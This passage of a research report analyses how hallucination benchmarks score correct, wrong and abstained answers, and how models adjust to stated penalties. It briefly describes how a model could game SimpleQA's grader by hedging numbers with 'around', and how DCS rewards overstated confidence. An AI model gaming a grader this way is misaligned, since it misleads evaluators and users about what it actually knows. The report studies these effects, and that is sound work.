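The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which it unusually defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The rate is meant to show how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Its denominator shrinks as the model gets more questions right, so a knowledgeable model can have a high rate while making few errors overall.

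The next table shows how much the measures can differ. Artificial Analysis published two of the three measures (accuracy, net score and hallucination rate) for each model, and the remaining columns are calculated from those two. The calculated values may be off by about a point because the published figures are rounded.

| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
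|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 81 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 | 49 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | 26 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, version 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, version 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 11 |

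At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models were above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would have come fourth. They add that even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

They also consider reducing the penalty to 0.5, which would lower the threshold to one third and change the order of some models. Before the reduction, Claude 4.5 Haiku beats GPT-5 on net score, although GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers. At 0.5, GPT-5 would score about 14 and Haiku about 5. The two change places at a penalty of about 0.83, so their order depends on a fairly small difference in how bad one thinks an error is.

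Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its general Intelligence Index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with a net score of 13, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In the same revision, Artificial Analysis removed three tests that give no credit for abstaining, including MMLU-Pro, one of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues had reviewed.

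In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 57%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 20, so it answered 37% of all questions wrongly. When it didn't give a right answer, it gave a wrong one about 86% of the time. The lowest such hallucination rate at the time was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20.

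By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking with a net score of 44, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A low rate alone is not evidence of knowledge, because a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. With so few errors, MiniCPM5-1B would have ranked among the top three on net score if its accuracy had been 45%. It did not, and its accuracy was presumably far lower, since Jackson and colleagues found that smaller models tend to answer fewer questions correctly.

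Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Carbon gave about 9 fewer correct answers and 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than Fable 5.1, so it ranks above Fable 5.1 only when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.54 points.

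Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. It made few errors but is not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly, compared with 68% for the most accurate model. Argon would overtake Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 3 points. That penalty may be sensible in medicine, but Carbon looks like the better source for most everyday questions.

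### When a right answer lowers the score

Taken alone, the hallucination rate gives a model no reason to answer, so the implied threshold for answering is 1. A wrong answer raises the rate. If the model has made any errors, correctly answering a question it would otherwise have declined also raises the rate, because the same number of errors is then divided by a smaller number.

This matters because the current Intelligence Index doesn't use the net score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience contributes 15% of the index in version 5.0.1. Accuracy accounts for 10 of those points, and 1 minus the hallucination rate accounts for the other 5. If A is accuracy and H the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the contribution is

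10A + 5(1 − H).

A model that refuses every question scores 5 of the 15 points. Across both parts of the score, answering one more question raises a model's expected total when its confidence exceeds 1/(3 − 2A − H), so the threshold depends on its results so far. The threshold is one third for a model that has answered nothing and about 0.58 for a model with Carbon's results.

With Fable 5.1's results, the formula gives more than 1, so abstaining always scores better than answering. Out of 100 questions, the model gets 68 right and 22 wrong, which contributes 8.36 points to the index. If it correctly answered one of the 10 remaining questions, the higher accuracy would add 0.10 points, but the hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, which would take away 0.11. The total would fall to 8.35. The loss is negligible, but a correct answer should not lower the score, and a plain net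 score would avoid this. Turning an error into a right answer still raises the contribution, so the index does reward knowledge.

### Scoring the probabilities themselves

All these rules look only at the answer that the model gives. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes scoring the probabilities behind it. The method adds "I don't know" as an option to a multiple-choice question and reads off the probability that the model gives to each option. The Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is then

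(P(correct) − P(wrong)) × (1 − P("I don't know")),

where P(wrong) is the total probability of all the wrong options. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a model that puts everything on "I don't know" gets 0.

Burns gives the example of two models that both assign a 40% probability to the right answer. The first assigns 59% to wrong answers and 1% to "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The second assigns 21% to wrong answers and 39% to "I don't know", and scores 0.12. Both would have the same accuracy, because each gives the right answer the highest probability.

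With equal weights for right and wrong, the threshold is 0.5, the same as for the net score. Users can change the weights to set another threshold. Burns suggests a weight of 3 on wrong answers for a threshold of 0.75. That weight conflicts with the paper's formal definition, which doesn't allow the wrong answers to weigh more than the right one and so would cap the threshold at 0.5.

Burns tested six small models on 12 existing benchmarks. On six of the benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, every model had a negative average score. The best result was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The model's accuracy on that test was 67.8%. Burns reads the negative scores as a sign of widespread overconfidence.

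The negative averages show only that these models put more probability on the wrong options combined than on the right one, and too little on "I don't know" to offset the difference. They don't measure how often the models would state something false. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options and puts none on "I don't know" scores −0.5, though it isn't confident in any answer. A model that puts 45% on the right answer and about 18% on each of three wrong ones scores −0.10, even though it would choose correctly. The models were also small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

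DCS is also a poor target for training, because a model trained to maximise it would sound certain of any answer it was more than half sure of. Suppose a model's most likely answer has probability q of being right, and the model puts a total probability m on answers and the rest on "I don't know". Its best choice is to put all of m on that answer, which earns (2q − 1)m² on average. If q is above 0.5, this is largest when m is 1, and if q is below 0.5, it is largest when m is 0. A model that is 60% sure of one answer and 40% sure of another would average 0.20 by claiming to be 100% sure of the first, but only 0.04 by reporting its real probabilities. Burns accepts that DCS doesn't reward honest probabilities and says that it is meant to discourage confident errors instead.

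### Hedged, partial and vague answers

All these scores for written answers depend on a grader sorting responses into a few categories, and many responses don't fit neatly. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on only two. The grader's instructions for difficult cases still matter, because they determine which expressions of uncertainty lose points.

SimpleQA's grader judges an answer by its content and ignores hedging. If a model names Barack Obama's daughters correctly but adds that it isn't sure, the answer is graded correct. If it says that one of his children may be called James and recommends checking, the answer is graded incorrect. An answer that offers three possible pairs of names is also graded incorrect, even if one pair is right. Under a penalty for incorrect answers, a hedged false answer would therefore lose as many points as a confident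 one, although the hedge might well protect the user.

AA-Omniscience's grader handles a similar case differently. In one of its examples, the question is who first proposed a certain thought experiment in philosophy, and the model replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the grader should mark the question as not attempted because the model said it didn't know. A model that says this therefore gets no credit for also naming the right person and no penalty for naming a wrong one.

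Incomplete answers are even harder to score. When the right answer is "Malia and Sasha", "Malia" counts as incorrect under SimpleQA's instructions, but a response that names Malia and says the model is unsure about the other daughter counts as not attempted. It seems right to reward the model for pointing out the gap. However, the published definition of "not attempted" covers any incomplete answer that doesn't contradict the reference, so it also covers "Malia" alone.

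A model can avoid a penalty for wrong answers by making its numbers vague. If a paper has 120,000 citations, SimpleQA's grader should mark "100k" as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted, because the vaguer answer neither confirms nor contradicts the right figure. If each incorrect answer loses one point, adding "around" avoids that loss. It probably doesn't lower the score when the number is right, since the grading instructions allow hedging around a correct answer. A model trained under such a penalty could learn to put "around" before every number without gaining knowledge or getting better at abstaining.

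Other researchers grade SimpleQA with their own instructions. In *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information in a model's parameters, the grader marks incomplete answers as incorrect, and answers too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted. Its prompt has none of the worked examples in OpenAI's prompt, so the grader has to distinguish incomplete answers from vague ones without them. Two papers can therefore report different abstention rates on SimpleQA for identical responses.

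AA-Omniscience has a category for partial answers, which are accurate but not at the right level of detail. For example, "25" is partially correct if the right value is 24.8. The boundaries are not entirely consistent. The instructions count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is 28 million. They also count "1.5" as incorrect when the question asks for the full version number, 1.5.0.

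A partial answer earns zero in the net score, the same as an abstention, so a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be fully right than wrong. Suppose a response has a 20% chance of being fully right, a 70% chance of being partially right and a 10% chance of being wrong. Answering earns 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. A model that answered only when it had at least a 50% chance of being fully right would abstain too often.

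The zero also means that an approximate answer scores no higher than "I don't know". Suppose a question asks for an exact date, and a model is certain of the year but has only a 40% chance of getting the day right. Giving a full date earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average. Giving only the year earns 0 if the grader accepts it as partial and −1 if the grader marks it incorrect for being incomplete. Saying "I don't know" always earns 0. The model should therefore say "I don't know", even though the user might have been content with the year.

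## How many correct answers do models give up when they hold back?

A leaderboard can show how many questions a model left unanswered, but not how many of those it would have got right. To find out, researchers have to run the model twice on the same questions, once free to abstain and once told to guess. Kalai and colleagues did this in their *Nature* paper, using the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. They also tested a simple filter that makes a model abstain when its answers disagree.

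### GPT-5-mini with and without guessing

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, each answered the questions twice, first with no extra instruction and then with a prompt telling them always to make their best guess. The first three columns of numbers are percentages of all questions, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Selective risk | Score per 100 questions, penalty 1 |
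|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, default | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 57% | −4.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 | 78% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, default | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 79% | −56.2 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 | 80% | −59.1 |

By holding back, GPT-5-mini gave up 5.8 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided 55.9 wrong ones. That is 0.10 correct answers lost per error avoided, so holding back raises its score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a tenth of the credit for a right one.

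When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered another 62 of every 100 questions, but only about 9% of those answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave by default. It therefore separated its better answers from its worse ones to a useful degree. If it had guessed at everything and then deleted answers at random until the default number remained, it would have kept about 8 correct answers per 100 questions instead of 16.

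Subtracting one run's accuracy from the other's assumes that the instruction changed only whether the model answered, but it may also have changed the answers themselves. The o4-mini results suggest that this second effect is small, because that model had almost no abstentions to turn into guesses and its accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. GPT-5-mini's loss of 5.8 points is much larger.

GPT-5-mini gave up few correct answers by holding back, partly because it got only about a fifth of the questions right even when it guessed. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates a related point with a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The second model may have many answers with confidence near the threshold, whereas the first has none.

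### How small a penalty reverses the ranking

GPT-5-mini's default accuracy is 4.6 points lower than o4-mini's, but it makes 56.0 fewer errors per 100 questions. Dividing 4.6 by 56.0 gives a break-even penalty of 0.08. A user would prefer o4-mini only if they thought a false answer was less than about a twelfth as bad as a correct answer is good.

When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%), a difference that Kalai and colleagues found unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.01). This suggests that o4-mini's lead in default accuracy did not reflect greater knowledge. The default figures had penalised GPT-5-mini for declining questions, some of which it could have answered correctly.

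At a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini scores far higher than o4-mini but still lower than a model that never answers, because most of the answers it gave were wrong. It left 63% of questions blank and still answered too many for that penalty. Its default behaviour scores better than both answering every question and answering none only when the penalty is between about 0.10 and 0.77.

OpenAI had published figures for the same two models the year before. In that run, GPT-5-mini (there called gpt-5-thinking-mini) got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. These figures give a break-even penalty of about 0.04, or between 0.02 and 0.06 allowing for rounding. The conclusion about o4-mini still holds, but GPT-5-mini's abstention rate differs by 11 points between the runs. Different settings may explain the gap, since for the *Nature*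 paper the researchers used the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, and kept its default settings. Whatever the cause, a single measurement of a model's abstention rate is weak evidence of how cautious the model is.

### Asking the same question twice

The larger models in the *Nature* paper were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues gave them a consistency check, which works in three steps:

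1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model then sees the question with both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the user gets the first answer. If they are not, the user gets "I don't know".

The idea is that a model with a fact in memory tends to produce it both times, while guesses tend to differ. In the version discussed here, the prompts contained no information about how answers would be scored. Each model's baseline was the average of the same two answers used in the check, so differences between lucky and unlucky runs largely cancel out.

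The main results are average scores at penalties of 0 and 1. At a penalty of 0, the score is the share of correct answers. At a penalty of 1, it is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 and 0.43 without the check, so it got 28% of the questions wrong. With the check, it scored 0.61 and 0.52, so it got 9% wrong. The same subtraction gives the rest of the table, in points per 100 questions.

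| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Correct answers lost | Errors avoided | Lost per error avoided | Same ratio if withheld at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 10 | 19 | 0.53 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 | 30 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 13 | 32 | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 3 | 10 | 0.30 | 1.2 |

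These figures are calculated from scores rounded to two decimals, so the correct answers lost could be off by up to one point and the errors avoided by up to two. The ratio of correct answers lost to errors avoided, which is also the break-even penalty, could therefore be 0.47 to 0.58 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.20 to 0.27 for GPT-5, 0.38 to 0.44 for Grok 4 and 0.20 to 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.5.

The check therefore starts to improve scores at a penalty of roughly 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the model. At a penalty of 1, it raises every model's score, by 7 points per 100 questions for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 23 for GPT-5. It lowers plain accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

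Gemini 3 Pro has the worst ratio, even though the check was good at selecting which of its answers to withhold. About a third of the withheld answers would have been right, compared with 72% of all the answers Gemini gave. For GPT-5, the figures are about 19% and 53%. The more a model knows, the more correct answers any imperfect check will withhold along with the errors.

The check removed only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's errors, compared with about two thirds of the other three models' errors. By default, Opus left about 33% of the questions unanswered, while the others left between 1% and 7%. Presumably Opus had already declined many of the questions on which its two guesses would have differed.

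When instructed to guess, Opus raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so its default caution had also been losing it correct answers. It got 30% of questions wrong by default and could have got at most 54% wrong when guessing, so its errors rose by at most 24 points. Its default caution therefore lost at least about 0.38 correct answers per error avoided, nearly four times the figure for GPT-5-mini. The other three models gained at most one point from the same instruction, because they already answered almost every question by default.

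### Why disagreement catches right answers too

Suppose a model gets a particular question right with probability p each time it tries. The check withholds a right answer when the first attempt is right and the second is wrong, which happens with probability p(1 − p). At p = 0.9 that is 9% of the time, and at p = 0.5 it is 25%.

The check avoids an error when the first attempt is wrong and the second gives a different answer. If the second answer is right, the check has avoided an error, and this order is exactly as likely as a right answer followed by a wrong one, which loses a correct answer. If the second answer is also wrong, the check avoids an error without losing a correct answer. So if the judge never makes a mistake, the check avoids at least one error for every correct answer it loses, and it can't lower the expected score at a penalty of 1 or more, however little the model knows.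 All four measured ratios are below 1, as this reasoning predicts.

The same reasoning gives a rough breakdown of the answer pairs for Gemini 3 Pro, which almost never abstained by default. Per 100 questions, about 61 pairs agreed on the right answer and 9 agreed on a wrong one. In about 20 pairs, one answer was right and the other wrong, and in 9 both were wrong but different. These figures again assume that the judge made no mistakes. If it treated two ways of writing the same date as a disagreement, more correct answers would be lost.

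The method cannot catch an error that appears in both answers, as in the 9 pairs that agreed on a wrong answer. A popular misconception of the kind TruthfulQA tests for would probably appear in both answers and pass the check. After the check, Claude Opus 4.5 still gave wrong answers to about 20% of the questions, more than any of the other models, although it had started with fewer errors than GPT-5 or Grok 4.

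The check also withholds the same answers whether the penalty for an error is half a point or nine points. With the check, Gemini 3 Pro scores better than it would by abstaining on every question up to a penalty of about 7, GPT-5 up to about 3, Grok 4 up to about 2.4 and Opus up to about 1.7. For higher penalties, one could require three or five matching answers, but this would lose more correct answers. Kalai and colleagues chose the two-answer version for its simplicity and note that other methods are more effective or cheaper, so these ratios shouldn't be read as the best available.

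### What newer system cards report

Developers publish a technical report, called a system card, with most major models. When a card gives the shares of questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer, readers can at least compare the model with its predecessor.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 on the public questions of AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more correct answers, but also more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the error bars.

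If the net scores are about equal, Mythos 5.1's extra errors must roughly match its extra correct answers. In that case, Mythos 5's greater caution lost it about one correct answer per error avoided, ten times GPT-5-mini's rate. A model that knows much more should have a higher rate, because its withheld guesses would more often be right. But the two Mythos versions may also differ in what they know, and the error bars are wide enough that the ratio could be well away from 1. On these results, Mythos 5.1 suits users who think a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good, while Mythos 5 probably suits those who think the opposite.

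Net scores from different sources are hard to compare. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Yet in the same month, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a net score of 43 out of 100 on its own run of the benchmark, while Anthropic reported 57 for Mythos 5.1 on the public questions. The choice of questions, the grading or the safeguards could each explain some of this 14-point gap, which is larger than many differences between competing models.

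Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the series, took 100Q-Hard, an internal Anthropic test of 100 hard questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that reproduces results from the model's system card, reports 60.1% of answers as correct and 12.9% as unsure, which leaves 27.0% wrong. When the model didn't have the right answer, it abstained about a third of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained three quarters of the time on SimpleQA, whose questions are easier to state but still difficult. Mythos Preview can't have given up more than 12.9 points of correct answers by abstaining, and probably gave up far fewer, but finding the number would require a second run in which the model is told to guess.

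Error rates alone are even less informative. In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that factual error rates rose on all six of OpenAI's measures compared with the version released earlier that month. Replies to a set of health questions were about 12% shorter, so shorter replies evidently don't guarantee fewer errors. OpenAI showed the error rates in a chart but didn't give the numbers in the text. Without the matching shares of correct answers and abstentions, nobody can work out whether the model gave more or fewer correct answers as its errors rose.

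### What the counts leave out

The break-even penalties weight every error equally. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the load limit of a lift, and that overstating the limit on a sign is worse than a small mistake in helping a student study. The consistency check responds only to disagreement, regardless of how much harm an error could do. If the harmful errors are mostly ones that a model repeats confidently, removing two thirds of all errors could remove much less than two thirds of the harm.

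OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. This ranking implies only that the penalty for a wrong answer is above zero. At a penalty of 0.1 the check would lower the scores of all four large models, and at 0.6 it would raise them all, so a developer can't decide from the ranking alone whether to use the check.

These calculations score an abstention as zero, although the user then has to look elsewhere and may give up or find a worse source. If each abstention instead loses a tenth of a point, GPT-5-mini's caution breaks even at a penalty of about 0.21 for a false answer, up from 0.10. For the consistency check, the break-even penalty rises from 0.53 to 0.68 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.23 to 0.36 for GPT-5. These penalties are still modest, but a small deduction repeated over many abstentions cancels much of the benefit.

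A model that says "I don't know" also withholds possible answers that a user could have checked. In the breakdown for Gemini 3 Pro, the two answers disagreed on about 29 questions in 100, and one of the two was right on about 20 of those. When the answers disagreed, a reply that gave both and said the model was unsure would have included the right one about two thirds of the time. SimpleQA's grader would mark such a reply as incorrect, even though someone with a search engine could probably check both answers quickly.

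Some users ignore warnings of low confidence, and for them, as Kalai and colleagues argue, it may be better to withhold a tentative answer. The value of a tentative answer depends on whether the user will check it, which a benchmark with three grades can't measure.

The check also takes more computation. It needs three calls to the model instead of one, and the judge can't start until both answers are finished. The experiment with the four large models cost $2,778.56. Across 4,326 questions, four models and five versions of the prompt, that is about 3 cents per question for the two answers and the judging. The extra cost is trivial for somebody who needs one important fact, but a company running a free chatbot would have to pay it on every question, including the many that the model would have answered correctly the first time.

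## Do models abstain more when told what an error costs?

The consistency check withholds the same answers whatever the penalty for an error. A model that is told the penalty could in principle do better, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and giving only its safest answers when the penalty is high. A test that states the scoring rule has an open rubric, and one that leaves it out has a closed rubric. Experiments with open rubrics have produced conflicting results on how much models adjust. Kalai and colleagues found that abstention rose with the stated threshold in nearly every case, while two other groups raised the penalty as high as 100 points and saw almost no change.

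### Stating the threshold on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions again, with a scoring rule added to each one. The rule gave abstaining 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the credit for abstaining rose.

The table gives scores per 100 questions at a penalty of 1, with and without the stated rule and the consistency check.

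| Model | Neither | Rule only | Check only | Rule and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule raised every score, by 3 points for Gemini and 20 for Grok. For GPT-5, Grok and Gemini, part of the gain must come from fewer errors. GPT-5 got 50% of the questions right when told to guess, so it presumably got no more than that right when offered credit for abstaining. Its score of 18 then means it made at most 32 errors per 100 questions, compared with 44 when no rule was stated. By the same reasoning, Grok made at least 20 fewer errors and Gemini at least 3 fewer. We can't tell this way whether Opus made fewer errors, because it already abstained on a third of the questions by default.

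These scores don't show how many correct answers the models gave up. GPT-5 gained 13 points, but it could have avoided 15 errors and lost 2 correct answers, or avoided 23 errors and lost 10.

For Gemini and GPT-5, the check alone worked better than the rule alone. Disagreement between two answers evidently revealed errors that these models still gave as answers when told the threshold. For Grok and Opus, the two methods scored about the same.

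The models moved in the right direction, but without the check all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. At a penalty of 3, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though the rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Gemini did not reach 75%, although it needed to improve by only a few points from the roughly 72% it got right when no rule was stated.

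Kalai and colleagues also report that the check improves scores at every penalty, including zero, when the rule is stated. Abstaining can't improve the score when the penalty is zero, so there they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead, which added one or two points. The result supports their argument that open rubrics give developers a reason to adopt such methods, but it isn't evidence that withholding answers can raise accuracy.

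### Penalties of up to 100 points

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran a similar test on 11 frontier models and got a very different result. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. The researchers stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, or none in a control run. When they stated a penalty, they allowed the models to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MedQA (medical licensing exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

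Some of that flatness is correct behaviour. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right and cannot tell which ones are doubtful. It should answer every question at any penalty below 9, earning an average of 0.8 points per question at a penalty of 1 and 0.4 at a penalty of 5. At penalties above 9 it should stop answering, because answering everything loses an average of 1.6 points per question at a penalty of 25 and 9.1 at 100. The models tested failed by continuing to answer at these higher penalties.

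Models trained to reason at length, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, did no better than the others and were sometimes among the least responsive. Mohamadi and colleagues suspect that training causes this, because the usual reward is zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked ten models for a confidence figure with each answer, so that they could compare what a model did with what its stated confidence implied. They used penalties from 0.1 to 100 on GPQA's hardest subset and on 128 questions each from GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam. Neither the stated confidence nor the abstention rate changed much with the penalty. Adding an instruction to avoid the penalty by abstaining when not confident enough also made almost no difference.

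To show what the models were losing, Wang and colleagues applied the threshold themselves and deleted every answer whose stated confidence fell below it. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 and the smaller GPT-5-nano's from −0.69 to almost exactly zero. The reported scores are divided by 1 + L to keep large penalties from dominating the averages.

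Even after the deletions, though, all ten models scored below zero on that test, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero because its average stated confidence was only 0.51, so almost none of its answers were above the threshold. GPT-4.1-mini had an average stated confidence of 0.91 but got well under a tenth of its answers right, and deleting its less confident answers left its score at −0.17.

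A model can score higher by ignoring its stated confidence. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged about 0.81, but it was right roughly 96% of the time. At penalties of 10 or more, acting on its stated confidence would have meant abstaining on nearly every question. It answered anyway and scored slightly higher as a result. Wang and colleagues count this as inconsistent, which it is by their definition, but following its stated confidence would have made the model abstain too often.

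A model with a flat curve may still have left some questions unanswered. On Humanity's Last Exam, at most about 27% of the answers GPT-5-mini gave appear to have been right. If it had answered every question, it would have scored −0.64 or lower at penalties of 10 or more. It averaged −0.54, so it must have left at least about a sixth of the questions without a usable answer. The size of the penalty seems to have done little to change how cautious it was.

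### Betting on boxes and betting on science questions

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, an anonymous paper submitted to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, may help explain why the models respond so little to stated penalties. It tested three models from 2024 on GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. The points for right and wrong answers varied, but refusing always earned zero. The table, taken from the paper, gives the percentage of questions each model refused.

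| Points for right / wrong | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 / −1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 / −1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 / −4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 / −8 | 6 | 22 | 5 |
| 0 / −1 | 7 | 42 | 6 |

In the first three rows, a blind guess among four options earns points on average, so a model should never refuse. In the last row, a right answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, so a model should refuse every question unless it is completely certain. Claude refused 42% of questions and the other two models refused 6–7%. At 1 / −8, a model should answer only if it is at least 89% confident. GPT-4o got about half the questions right when it had to answer them all, yet it refused only 6% of them.

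The same three models could do the arithmetic. In another test, they could open one of four boxes, only one of which held a prize, or open none. They declined 93–100% of the time when the odds were against them. The researchers read 100 responses from each task. The models calculated the expected value in 95 of the responses about boxes but in only 4 of those about science questions, all 4 correctly.

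In one of the other 96 responses, a model put its confidence at 95% under the 1 / −8 rule and concluded that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain. But at that confidence, answering would have earned 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points on average. Judging by feel can therefore make a model too cautious as well as too willing to answer.

The researchers next split the task into three separate calls, in which the model answered the question, rated its confidence and then decided whether to submit the answer. At 1 / −8 on GPQA, the average score of six models was −3.66 per question with no rule stated, −3.47 with the rule stated and −1.31 with the three calls. All three averages are below the zero a model would score by never answering, so the improvement might have come only from answering less. But on the easier MMLU questions, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.12 to 0.33. Withholding answers at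 random could not have raised the score above zero, so GPT-4o must have withheld mostly wrong answers. Asking for the same three steps within a single prompt gave no consistent benefit.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, looked for a prompt that would make models abstain on the right questions. Their prompt asks for a confidence figure, states the payoffs and adds five general principles, such as always telling the truth. In the standard version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. A model that abstained also had to give its best guess, so the researchers could count how many withheld answers were right.

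Most of their tests used GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. They then changed one payoff at a time by a factor of 100. In the table, the threshold is the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, given all three payoffs.

| Correct / wrong / abstain | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
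| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 94% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 91% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | never answer | 78% | 68% |

Increasing the penalty from 1 to 100 had practically no effect on how often the model abstained, although a penalty of 100 should have stopped it from answering almost anything. Increasing the reward for abstaining had a large effect. But even when saying "I don't know" earned 40 points and a correct answer earned at most 1, the model still gave about two thirds of the right answers it had. It seems to have responded more to the prominence of the reward than to the confidence threshold for answering that the payoffs imply.

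The full prompt improved on no instructions. Without instructions, GPT-5 mini got 45% of answers right and 52% wrong. With the full prompt, it got 36% right and 20% wrong, so it lost 0.28 correct answers for each error avoided. A much simpler prompt told it to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. With that prompt it got 23% right and 6% wrong, losing 0.50 correct answers for each error avoided, which Zong and colleagues describe as excessive abstention.

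Scored by the payoffs in the I-CALM prompt, however, the simpler prompt did better. With 0.4 points for each abstention, it scored about 45 points per 100 questions, while the full I-CALM prompt scored 34 and never answering would score 40. Only 64% of the answers given under the I-CALM prompt were right, below the 70% needed to score as well as abstaining.

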